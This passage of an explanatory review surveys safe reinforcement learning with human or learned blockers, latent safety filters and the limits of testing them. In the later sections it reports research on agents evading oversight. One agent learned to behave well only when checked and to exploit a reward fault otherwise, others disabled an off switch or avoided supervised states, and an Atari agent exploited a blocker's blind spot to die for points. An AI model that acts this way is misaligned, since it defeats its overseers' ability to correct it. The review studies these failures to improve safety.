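This supports the central idea, since a blocker that evaluates only the next action cannot intervene at a good time in a task like PuckWorld-L. But the researchers knew the tasks well enough to choose a suitable look-ahead for each. In PuckWorld-L, ten steps at top speed cover 0.25 units, well over the stopping distance. In a new task, someone would have to know roughly how long the agent takes to escape danger before it has ever been in danger.

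A very long look-ahead has drawbacks too. Prediction errors accumulate, and the rollout assumes that the agent will keep following its current policy. Early in training that policy is close to random, and a random driver will eventually hit something. With a look-ahead of several hundred steps, MBHI might therefore block nearly every action, including many harmless ones.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash et al., 2019) combined a model-predictive controller with a blocker that stops dangerous actions. A person did the blocking for the first 1,000 steps, then a network trained on those decisions took over. In a simple grid world, this method led to 7 catastrophes, compared with 54 for a model-free approach. In Island Navigation, where an agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water, the totals were 22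 and 157.

Both reductions are about 86 per cent, which is a large improvement but leaves the number of catastrophes far from zero. They also provide little evidence about non-local catastrophes, because an agent in Island Navigation moves one square at a time without momentum and can always avoid the water with its last action. The dynamics model probably helped mainly because the agent learned the task in fewer steps and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

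### Doing without a fixed look-ahead

Newer systems called latent safety filters replace the fixed number of steps with a calculation of whether the agent can still escape. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier on labelled camera images. It gives each state a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the state is a failure and positive otherwise. They then look for a function V that satisfies

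V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a, and the maximum runs over all actions. V(s) is negative if s is already a failure, or if every available action leads to a state in which V is negative. A negative value therefore means that the agent will fail whatever it does. The method is called reachability analysis, and the states where V is not negative correspond to the feasible zone described earlier.

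When the puck in PuckWorld-L is at top speed and 0.10 units from the barrier, it isn't touching anything, so ℓ is positive. But it needs 0.156 units to stop, so V is negative unless the puck can steer round the barrier. The equation passes the danger back from each state to the ones before it, so nobody has to specify how many steps to look ahead.

MBHI predicts what the current policy will do, while V describes the best that any policy could do. A clumsy agent heading for the barrier from far away may trigger MBHI, but V stays positive as long as a better driver could still stop. A filter based on V therefore intervenes later and leaves the agent more freedom to explore. It also has less room for error, so researchers usually intervene slightly before V reaches zero.

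"Latent" refers to the compressed description of a camera image that the system uses as its state. A dynamics model that predicts these descriptions is usually called a world model. The descriptions can have hundreds of dimensions, too many to solve the equation exactly, so the researchers use reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate V and learn a policy that steers away from failure. In a simple driving task where the exact answer was known, this policy kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible, compared with 246 for a version that knew the car's true position.

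Nakamura and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen. V had already indicated at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, that the failure could no longer be avoided. The table shows the results of 50 runs with each method. SQRL, the comparison method, estimates the risk of a future failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

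| Safety filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold prevented only three more failures but made the robot give up in most runs. With the latent filter, the robot failed less often and gave up less often, although it still failed in 10 of 50 runs.

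These latent filters protected policies that had finished learning. Their world model was built from recorded data, including failures, and did not change afterwards. MBHI has to work while the agent's behaviour is still changing, so results for latent filters are only indirect evidence about safety during training.

### When the model is wrong near the danger

Saunders and colleagues suggested model-based learning as a remedy for HIRL's weaknesses, but a learned model is reliable only near its training data. Blocking makes this problem worse, because the more reliably a system keeps the puck away from the barrier, the less its models learn about the area around it.

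In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a car that had to avoid two regions, but the training data contained no case of the car entering one of them. When the world model was used to predict such a case, the predicted car jumped out of the forbidden region and reappeared in a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction would have no basis for intervening.

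Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a state as unsafe if the car could avoid a collision only by turning right, because the model contained no right turns. This error restricts the car's movement somewhat, while the one that Seo and colleagues describe can cause a crash.

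Their remedy, UNISafe, treats the model's ignorance as a danger in its own right. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions disagree. If the disagreement u exceeds a limit ε, the state counts as a failure:

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The filter then steers the robot away from known failures and from situations the model does not cover. Seo and colleagues choose ε using held-out recordings, so that the system rarely treats familiar situations as unfamiliar.

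UNISafe was tested in 1,000 simulated runs in which a robot had to pull out the middle block of a stack. The robot failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8 per cent of runs unfinished, compared with 1 per cent for the ordinary filter. A cruder measure of uncertainty, which also counted random variation in the environment, reduced failures to 18 per cent but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished.

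Disagreement among the networks is a sign of unreliable predictions only if they make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a simulated driving task. The car moved 1.5 times as fast there as in the training data. All the networks had learned from the same dry road, so they made the same wrong prediction and hardly disagreed. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its limit until the car crashed. An ensemble of dynamics models like MBHI's would have the same weakness, since its members also learn from the same experience.

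In the puck example, such an error could make the warning come too late. If the puck slid 1.5 times as fast with the same brakes, its stopping distance would rise by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, to about 0.35 units, but a ten-step rollout based on the old speed would still cover only 0.25 units.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted state ẑ and the state z that the robot observes one step later. Their method uses recent errors to calculate a radius q, up to a fixed maximum, and looks for the lowest value of V among all states within q of the next prediction. When the model has been accurate, q is small and the filter behaves almost normally, but if the car has just travelled further than expected, q grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

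In the slippery zone, the new method steered the car away from the obstacle, while three other versions hit it. A second test replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but this was fast enough for a robot that made 15 decisions a second.

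The method can react only after it detects an error, so the car must already be on the ice. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not on how often the robot fails. With their simulation settings, the limit allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47 per cent of the steps in a run of 100, and in about 30 per cent in a very long run. The limit holds with 95 per cent probability and assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. An agent that is still learning would regularly violate this assumption.

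A different response is to predict only a short way ahead. Yin and colleagues, whose WHIRL system predicts operator takeovers, found that longer rollouts accumulated errors on their robot hand without improving the learning targets, so they predict a single step. This works because an operator usually takes over before a failure, which makes a likely takeover an early warning. The network learns when the operator, who is looking ahead, tends to become concerned. WHIRL therefore requires more of the overseer than MBHI does, because the overseer must anticipate failures and not just label the present state, which would give no such warning.

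### When safe and unsafe cases look the same

A blocker can also fail because its input lacks the information it needs. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study a ball that has to get past a block. The same push can be safe or unsafe depending on where the block is. If the world model's compressed description of the image omits the block's position, the blocker cannot tell the two cases apart and must allow both or refuse both, and training its classifier for longer does not help.

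Mootz and colleagues measure how much safe and unsafe actions overlap by sorting recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions in similar-looking states. The overlap is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. For example, if 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, the overlap is 30 per cent. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to block every recorded unsafe action.

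They compared three ways of using the safety labels: training a classifier on the finished world model, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. At the same limit on misses, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This makes sense because a world model learns to predict how the scene will change, and a small stationary block may contribute little to that prediction even if it matters a great deal for safety.

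The result is relevant to MBHI because MBHI's blockers score predicted states. A separate encoder that processes only real camera images can score the current state more accurately, but it cannot score states that exist only in a rollout. A look-ahead system therefore needs a dynamics model that also predicts the details the person's judgment depends on.

### Dangers other than obstacles

Every catastrophe in the MBHI experiments was contact with an obstacle, so the experiments did not test whether MBHI's blockers can learn a danger that nobody can define.

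Nakamura and colleagues came closer with a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. Spilling is easy to see but hard to describe in terms of the robot's joints and camera pixels, and the sweets inside the bag are partly hidden. They recorded 1,000 runs with random movements, 150 runs in which a person picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 in which sweets fell out. They labelled the visible spills by hand.

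A badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter hardly affected a well-trained policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 runs with or without it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag but let the person lift it safely by the open end.

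This is good evidence that hand labels and a learned model can together prevent a danger that is hard to put into a formula. But most people would agree on how to label this event, and the training data included 150 deliberate spills of sweets, which do little harm. Deliberately hitting pedestrians to collect similar data would be unacceptable.

The filter also worked with sweet bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two stiffer kinds of bag. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model could not predict how the stiffer material would move. The classifier may well have recognised a spill from these bags too.

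Such a filter is also hard to adapt to a new definition of unsafe, because V has to be recalculated for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a version that avoids this recalculation. During training, it uses images from the recorded data as examples of possible constraints, so the filter learns to avoid whatever a given image shows. At run time, a user supplies an image of the situation the robot should avoid. Two people with different standards could then use the same filter with different images, as long as what each objects to can be shown in an image, such as a spill. A single image would not show that a car is changing lanes too aggressively.

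## What does an agent learn when it is overridden?

A blocker can prevent a catastrophe without changing the policy that would have caused it. If a driving agent selects an action that would hit a pedestrian and the blocker brakes instead, the agent may select the same action next time. Anyone who wants to remove the blocker needs to know whether the agent's own policy has become safe.

### Penalties without blocking

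Saunders and colleagues compared HIRL with an agent that received penalties but was free to act. In Pong, a human overseer first blocked all of this agent's catastrophic actions. The blocking then stopped, but the penalties continued. In Pong and Road Runner, a single penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe could never pay. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty.)

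The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without any oversight. But the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the three games, even though one would expect the agent to stop after causing a few.

There were two likely explanations: the agent chose actions at random from its policy, so it occasionally took even very improbable ones, or further learning might have been undoing what it had already learned. To test these, the researchers counted how often a HIRL agent in Pong attempted a catastrophe while the blocker was protecting it. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and they stopped the learning by setting the learning rate to zero. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

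| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always taken | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, the rate of attempted catastrophes was higher without randomness than with it. With learning off, the rate fell to a quarter, or to zero if the randomness was also removed. So randomness explains some of the attempts, but learning explains most of them. Without a blocker, a rate of 0.012 per episode would mean about 120 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes.

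This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" describes the sudden loss of something learned, not the actions the overseer blocks. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that fits recent experience can also change the network's output for states the agent hasn't visited lately. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties, and nothing corrects the output for states near the zone. Eventually the agent tries the forbidden action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Even after an ordinary agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

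Freezing the network after training would stop the forgetting, but it would not make the training safer, and the agent could no longer adapt.

An agent can also score well and stay dangerous for reasons other than forgetting. In a grid world with lava in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unprotected agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. The agent could slip in this grid world, so chance may have contributed to the violations. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that the reward may not cover the danger. For example, a car rewarded for arriving with enough fuel has no incentive to avoid collisions on the way.

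### Keeping the dangerous examples

MBHI has a remedy for forgetting. Its learning algorithm trains on small batches from a replay buffer, which stores up to a million past steps. When the buffer is full, new steps replace old ones. Unsafe steps are rare and become rarer as the agent improves, so they gradually disappear from the training data.

Xu and colleagues therefore split the buffer into a safe part and an unsafe part, and draw half of every 512-step batch from each. If one stored step in 10,000 is unsafe, about 95 per cent of batches from an unsplit buffer contain no unsafe steps, while every batch from the split buffer contains 256.

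Such batches overstate how common danger is, so the algorithm also gives the over-represented steps less weight. With a full correction, unsafe steps would count for no more, on average, than they did in a single buffer. The benefit would then be that every batch includes unsafe steps and newer safe steps can no longer push them out.

Xu and colleagues also gave their extended version of HIRL a split buffer. This version caused far fewer catastrophes than the underlying learning algorithm alone, which kept causing them even after its performance had levelled off. They attribute the difference to the buffer, but this version also had a blocker and penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much the buffer contributed. The method also needs some unsafe steps to store, and it would get none if the blocker never failed.

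### When the environment receives a different action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out what different algorithms learn if someone overrides their actions. They add one component to the Markov decision process and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The new component is

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy itself chooses a. Suppose that near a pedestrian the car's policy chooses "keep going" with probability 0.9 and "brake" with probability 0.1, and the overseer turns every "keep going" into "brake". The environment then receives "brake" with probability 1. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural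 network before letting it proceed.

Q-learning, as described earlier, moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here a is the action that the environment received. If the overseer turned "keep going" into "brake", the agent updates its estimate for "brake", and that estimate is correct, because braking did lead to r and s′. The maximum runs over all actions in the next state, including those the overseer would replace. The estimates stop changing, on average, when

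Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

P_A does not appear in this equation, so an agent without an overseer would solve the same equation and learn the same policy. If the overseer overrides the car at every crossing, the car doesn't learn to take a route with less supervision, but it also doesn't learn to brake unless its reward already penalizes collisions.

The proof requires the environment to receive every action in every state infinitely often. An overseer who reliably blocks "keep going" near pedestrians violates this condition. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, its estimate for "keep going" in those states stays at its starting value. A neural network will instead produce an estimate based on similar states. The theorem therefore does not establish what an agent learns when an overseer prevents every catastrophe.

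### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong first proved the result for Q-learning in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They considered interruptions, in which a fixed policy temporarily takes control of the agent. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

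An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it learns to act as if they would not interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or provoke interruptions.

Their proof has the same difficulty with complete blocking, because the agent can explore only if interruptions sometimes fail to take effect. The probability θ that an interruption takes effect can still rise towards 1. The proof allows, for example, θ = 1 − c / log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7 per cent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but never to zero. Occasional failures are acceptable when interrupting a robot in the rain, but not when stopping a car heading towards a pedestrian.

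### Why another algorithm avoids supervision

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is one particular next action instead of the best one. Overrides make this rule ambiguous, because a′ could be the action the policy would choose or the one the environment receives. Langlois and Everitt call the version that uses the policy's action virtual Sarsa. Overrides again drop out of the equation, and the algorithm converges to the same policy as Q-learning if its random exploration fades. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment receives. It counts the reward the agent will lose through future overrides, so it assigns lower values to states with many overrides.

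Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence with a small example in which γ is 0.5. In the first of two states, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. There it can earn another 1, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is better than staying:

1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, compared with 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8

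If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving to the second state is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.75

An agent that counts interruptions therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. A Q-learning agent still learns the value of 2 and keeps moving to the second state.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides, but it chooses its present action as if that action will not be overridden. It can therefore learn to go where supervision is lighter, but not to adjust an action so that the overseer allows it. In some tasks it has no stable solution.

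An algorithm that directly maximises reward can learn to avoid supervised states and to look harmless to the overseer. Evolution strategies, for example, try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward. That total depends on everything the policy affects, including how often the overseer steps in, so the search favours both behaviours. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether algorithms that search for policies in this way could be made safely interruptible.

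### Four algorithms under a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a task with a deliberately faulty reward. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and in 10 per cent of cases it ends up in the other one. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the fault. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the fault in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3.

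Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column is the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Intended behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
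| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did much worse because the supervisor repeatedly caught them and they never adapted. Empirical Sarsa switched to choosing the simulation, where the supervisor doesn't intervene. The evolution strategy produced a policy that earned the most reward and defeated the check by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the fault in reality.

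Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, because their behaviour makes the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument while someone is watching, but if the supervisor left, nothing would stop these agents from exploiting the fault.

Ignoring overrides is also a drawback when the agent should avoid the change to its actions. In one grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but 90 per cent of its actions are random afterwards. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm either took both kinds of change to its actions into account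 or ignored both.

The agents in two of the three HIRL games used A3C, which these results don't cover. In an additional experiment, Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that, like A3C, follows an estimated gradient. The agent chose among rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the system tended to execute the actions that the agent's policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other four algorithms and ended with an average reward of −0.54, slightly below Q-learning's −0.46. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour for later work.

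Langlois and Everitt use causal diagrams to work out which algorithms have an incentive to escape overrides. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that such diagrams can mislead if some parts of the system adapt to others. It redraws the diagram for overrides, because readers could take the original to mean that the agent observes an override before it decides. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't depend on the diagrams.

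### What a penalty changes

The theorem about Q-learning assumes that an override changes the action but not the reward function. HIRL also changes the reward by penalizing the action the agent proposed. To the agent, "keep going" near a pedestrian is then an action that incurs a large penalty and stops the car. The override has become part of the environment, which Q-learning takes into account. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the proposed action in this way would teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky.

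Penalizing the agent for blocked actions also gives it a reason to avoid the overseer. Suppose two equally long streets lead to a car's destination. On the first, the overseer blocks two actions per trip, and the car receives a penalty of 10 for each. On the second, the overseer has a poor view and blocks nothing. If we ignore discounting, the second street is worth 20 more to a car that receives penalties, even if it is more dangerous. A Q-learning car that receives no penalties and records the executed actions would not take the overseer's poor view into account.

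When the penalty for being blocked is larger than all the reward the agent could get in an episode, as in Pong, the agent has a strong incentive to avoid even one block. It may do so by acting safely, but also by not doing the task, like the Lunar Lander agent that never landed, or by finding unsafe actions that the blocker misses.

Leaving out the penalty has the opposite drawback, as an experiment by Xu and colleagues shows. In their puck tasks, the agent earns 100 for reaching the target and −100 for touching the barrier, which also ends the episode. They trained one version of MBHI without penalties for danger that the blocker predicted. If the blocker worked perfectly, the puck would never touch the barrier, so the agent would never experience the −100 and would have no reason to steer around it. In about a quarter of episodes, its path to the target would lead through the barrier. Without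 protection, its expected reward would therefore be

0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50

The trained agent did better than 50 because the real blocker sometimes failed and the agent learned from the collisions. A better blocker would therefore have left the agent less safe without the blocker. The agent's results still varied more than those of the versions with penalties, and it did not find the best policy.

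*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in systems that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a car's sharpest safe steering angle is 10 degrees. The system steers at 10 whether the agent proposes 15 or 40. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 15 was closer to the safe limit. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the agent's proposed actions never became safe, and even the corrected action was not the best safe one.

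A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, for example with its square. The car would then receive a penalty of 25 units for proposing 15 degrees and 900 for proposing 40, which shows it which way to improve. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such penalties often worked better than constant ones or none. They also point out that a penalty changes the learning objective.

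An agent that learns nothing from being overridden has no reason to work against the overseer, but it may remain unsafe when no overseer is present. Penalizing overrides can teach the agent to avoid danger, but it then loses reward whenever it is blocked, which gives it a reason to work against the overseer.

MBHI eases the dilemma by penalising dangerous states instead of blocked actions. The agent loses reward according to the average catastrophe score that the blockers give a state, whether or not the system intervenes. In the puck tasks, the penalty equals this score up to 0.92 and is 100 times the score above that. A state with a score of 0.90 therefore carries a penalty of 0.9, and one with a score of 0.95 carries a penalty of 95. Without this steep increase, the agent still occasionally attempted catastrophes. Lowering the 0.92 threshold slowed learning without reducing the number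 of catastrophes.

Under this scheme, the agent gains nothing by preventing an intervention in a state that the blockers recognise as dangerous, but it still has an incentive to reach dangerous states that they wrongly score as safe.

There is also some evidence that an agent can learn to stay safe after intervention ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) presents SAILR, an algorithm with safety guarantees for both training and later use without the intervention mechanism. The algorithm is designed to avoid undesirable states as much as possible, which is a weaker goal than never entering one.

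HIRL never removes its blocker, so the agent's own policy never has to be safe. But the blocker must then stop every unsafe action the agent attempts. The Pong agent makes 0.012 attempts per episode, or about one every 83 episodes, for as long as it keeps learning.

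## When does the imitator miss a danger?

HIRL relies on its blocker permanently, so if the blocker misses even one kind of danger, the agent can keep causing catastrophes for as long as it runs. In Road Runner, the agent found a danger the blocker missed and kept returning to it because dying there earned points.

### Dying for points

The bird can easily avoid losing a life on Level 1 by running away from the coyote. But if it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where agents score more points than on Level 2 because they take a long time to master Level 2. Saunders and colleagues call this the score exploit.

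An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of the exploit, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the bird moving along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote. This agent averaged one death per 500 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight.

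The death rate had also jumped a few times before that. The agent's reward fell during those spikes, so the agent learned to avoid what it was doing, and the death rate came back down. In the corner, dying increased the reward, so the deaths continued.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames the blocker had learned from, and retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, to the 0.0001 per frame reported earlier.

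Twenty minutes is little time for such an improvement, but the result doesn't establish what had gone wrong. Saunders and colleagues presume that the network misclassified the corner because it looks so different from the rest of the screen. Yet correcting labels adds no new pictures of the corner. Perhaps some of the wrong labels had marked contact with the coyote as harmless, and the network generalized from them to the corner.

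### Where the gaps come from

A blocker learns from the situations that an unskilled agent gets into, but must then judge the agent as it improves. This distribution shift can cause misses even if every label is correct and the agent gains nothing from danger. It did little harm in Pong, where a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone looks much the same late in training as at the start. In Road Runner, the bird can meet the coyote in many places, and an unskilled agent reaches only some of them, so the blocker's training data leaves out the rest.

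Reward can make a rare missed danger common. Suppose random exploration leads the agent, once in 10,000 episodes, to a way of dying that the blocker doesn't recognise. Learning makes this death rarer if it loses points but more common if it earns them, until it may happen in every episode. The blocker's penalties strengthen the incentive to die in unrecognised ways, because only those deaths still earn points. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that a blocker exists. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as carrying out a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies.

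The damage from wrong labels depends on their pattern. If the overseer overlooks one catastrophe in ten at random, a network that fits the labels perfectly will still give catastrophic actions a score of about 0.9, far above a threshold of 0.05. But if the overseer always overlooks deaths in one corner of the screen, the score there will be close to zero, and no usable threshold will catch them. A test on held-out examples won't expose this error if the same person labelled them, because the blocker's outputs will match the labels. Looking for frames where the blocker's output and the label differ, as Saunders and colleagues did, finds isolated slips but not mistakes that the network has learned.

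Late dangers, such as deaths on Level 2, can arise only after the person stops watching, so better labelling of the early frames would not help prevent them.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a blocker catches all n catastrophes in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

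(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 120 test cases, this gives the 2.5 per cent mentioned earlier. An agent that attempts 1,000 catastrophes could then get 25 past the blocker. Bounding the miss rate at one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 test cases without a miss. Even that bound is weak if no catastrophe is acceptable, because a blocker with this miss rate has a 63 per cent chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts. To be confident of a 95 per cent chance of no misses in 1,000 attempts would take nearly 60,000 test cases without a miss.

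Systems that rarely fail need even more testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives an example in which a policy is not worth using if it fails more than once in 100 million miles. By the same formula, confirming that a policy meets this standard would take about 300 million miles without a failure.

False alarms also become a bigger problem when dangers are rare. In Pong, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe while the person was overseeing the agent, but only about one in 100,000 was after the agent had learned to avoid the zone. Suppose a blocker catches every catastrophe and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe observations. At first, it raises fewer than two false alarms for each true one. Later, the same blocker raises about 1,000 for each true one.

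Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of safe actions may be tolerable if the alarm only blocks them. But if each alarm calls a person, a car that makes ten decisions a second will call someone about every ten seconds, even though real dangers are almost three hours apart on average.

Both calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the blocker will handle, which stops being true as the agent learns. Suppose 99 per cent of the agent's early attempts are of a familiar type, of which the blocker misses 0.1 per cent, and the rest are of a rare type, of which it misses 90 per cent. The overall miss rate is about 1 per cent, and a test with 120 cases has a 30 per cent chance of showing no misses. If the rare type later makes up half of all attempts, the miss rate rises to 45 per cent. An agent that receives a penalty for every block is likely to shift towards the rare type,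 because those attempts are blocked less often. More test cases from the early stage would tighten the bound for that stage only.

### Safety critics in changed conditions

Recent robot systems often use a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation later on. It does a blocker's job and also learns from past cases. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) measured how well such critics work when conditions change. In simulation, they changed the appearance and set-up of two tasks: pulling the middle block out of a stack and putting a nut on a peg. In the third task, in which a real robot arm inserted a USB plug, they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. The table shows the percentage of unsafe runs that each critic detected.

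| Task | Single critic: usual / changed | Ensemble: usual / changed | SEVI: usual / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 77 / 61 | 86 / 63 | 92 / 73 |
| Nut | 23 / 38 | 39 / 34 | 66 / 48 |
| USB plug | 58 / 51 | 82 / 43 | 82 / 57 |

The single critic's apparent improvement in the nut task came with a rise in false alarms from 19 to 41 per cent of safe runs. The ensemble's results for the USB plug are more worrying. Its misses rose from 18 to 57 per cent while its false alarms fell from 25 to 15 per cent, so it would have seemed to improve if judged only by false alarms.

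SEVI's critic produces an estimate of its own uncertainty along with the risk. The uncertainty is

u = (expected noise in the data) / ν

where ν is the amount of evidence that supports the estimate. The error of an average shrinks in a similar way as the number of measurements grows. If ν rises from 2 to 8, the uncertainty falls to a quarter. A recovery policy, which learned from recordings of a person steering the robot out of trouble, takes over when either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold.

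During training, this rule led to 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events across the three tasks than a rule based on risk alone. In the USB plug task, a three-hour session averaged 15 unsafe events with this rule, 32 with the risk-only rule and 56 with a system that had no safety critic. Uncertainty therefore adds useful information to the risk estimate. But 15 unsafe events in three hours would be far too many if each were a catastrophe, and Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not guarantee zero violations.

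A critic can also be cautious everywhere by deliberately overestimating costs, but then the agent may learn little. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which is most cautious where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. If u is the critic's uncertainty about an action, the weight given to caution is

log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average

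The method also finds the most uncertain examples and estimates their costs from the nearest examples the critic is confident about. Removing this step raised the cost in all six test tasks.

In a simulated task where a car has to press buttons among hazards, the agent with the new critic had an average cost of 6.0, compared with 9.5 for an agent without a safety critic. The headline figure of nearly 40 per cent comes from this comparison. The new critic's advantage over other critics is smaller and mostly in the reward. An agent with a uniformly cautious critic had a lower cost of 5.6, but earned a reward of 5.5, compared with 6.4 for the agent with the new critic. Both agents exceeded the cost limit of 5.

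These results suggest that well-placed caution can sacrifice less reward. The experiments do not test whether the critic still works when the agent can gain reward from its errors, and Bethell and colleagues leave adversarial environments to future work. Estimating unknown costs from familiar neighbours could even hide a gap like the corner in Road Runner if the neighbouring positions are safe.

### Calling the person back

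Letting the overseer take a break, and calling them back when the agent is about to enter a new region, would address both shift and late dangers. However, Saunders and colleagues require that, for every new kind of catastrophe, the system either block the action itself or make sure that the person is watching. This allows false alarms but no misses. In some environments the person need not be on call, because the system can hold back a suspicious action until somebody has time to judge it.

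Plaut and colleagues work out when such a scheme can succeed in theory. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. They assume that for some number L and any two situations x and x′

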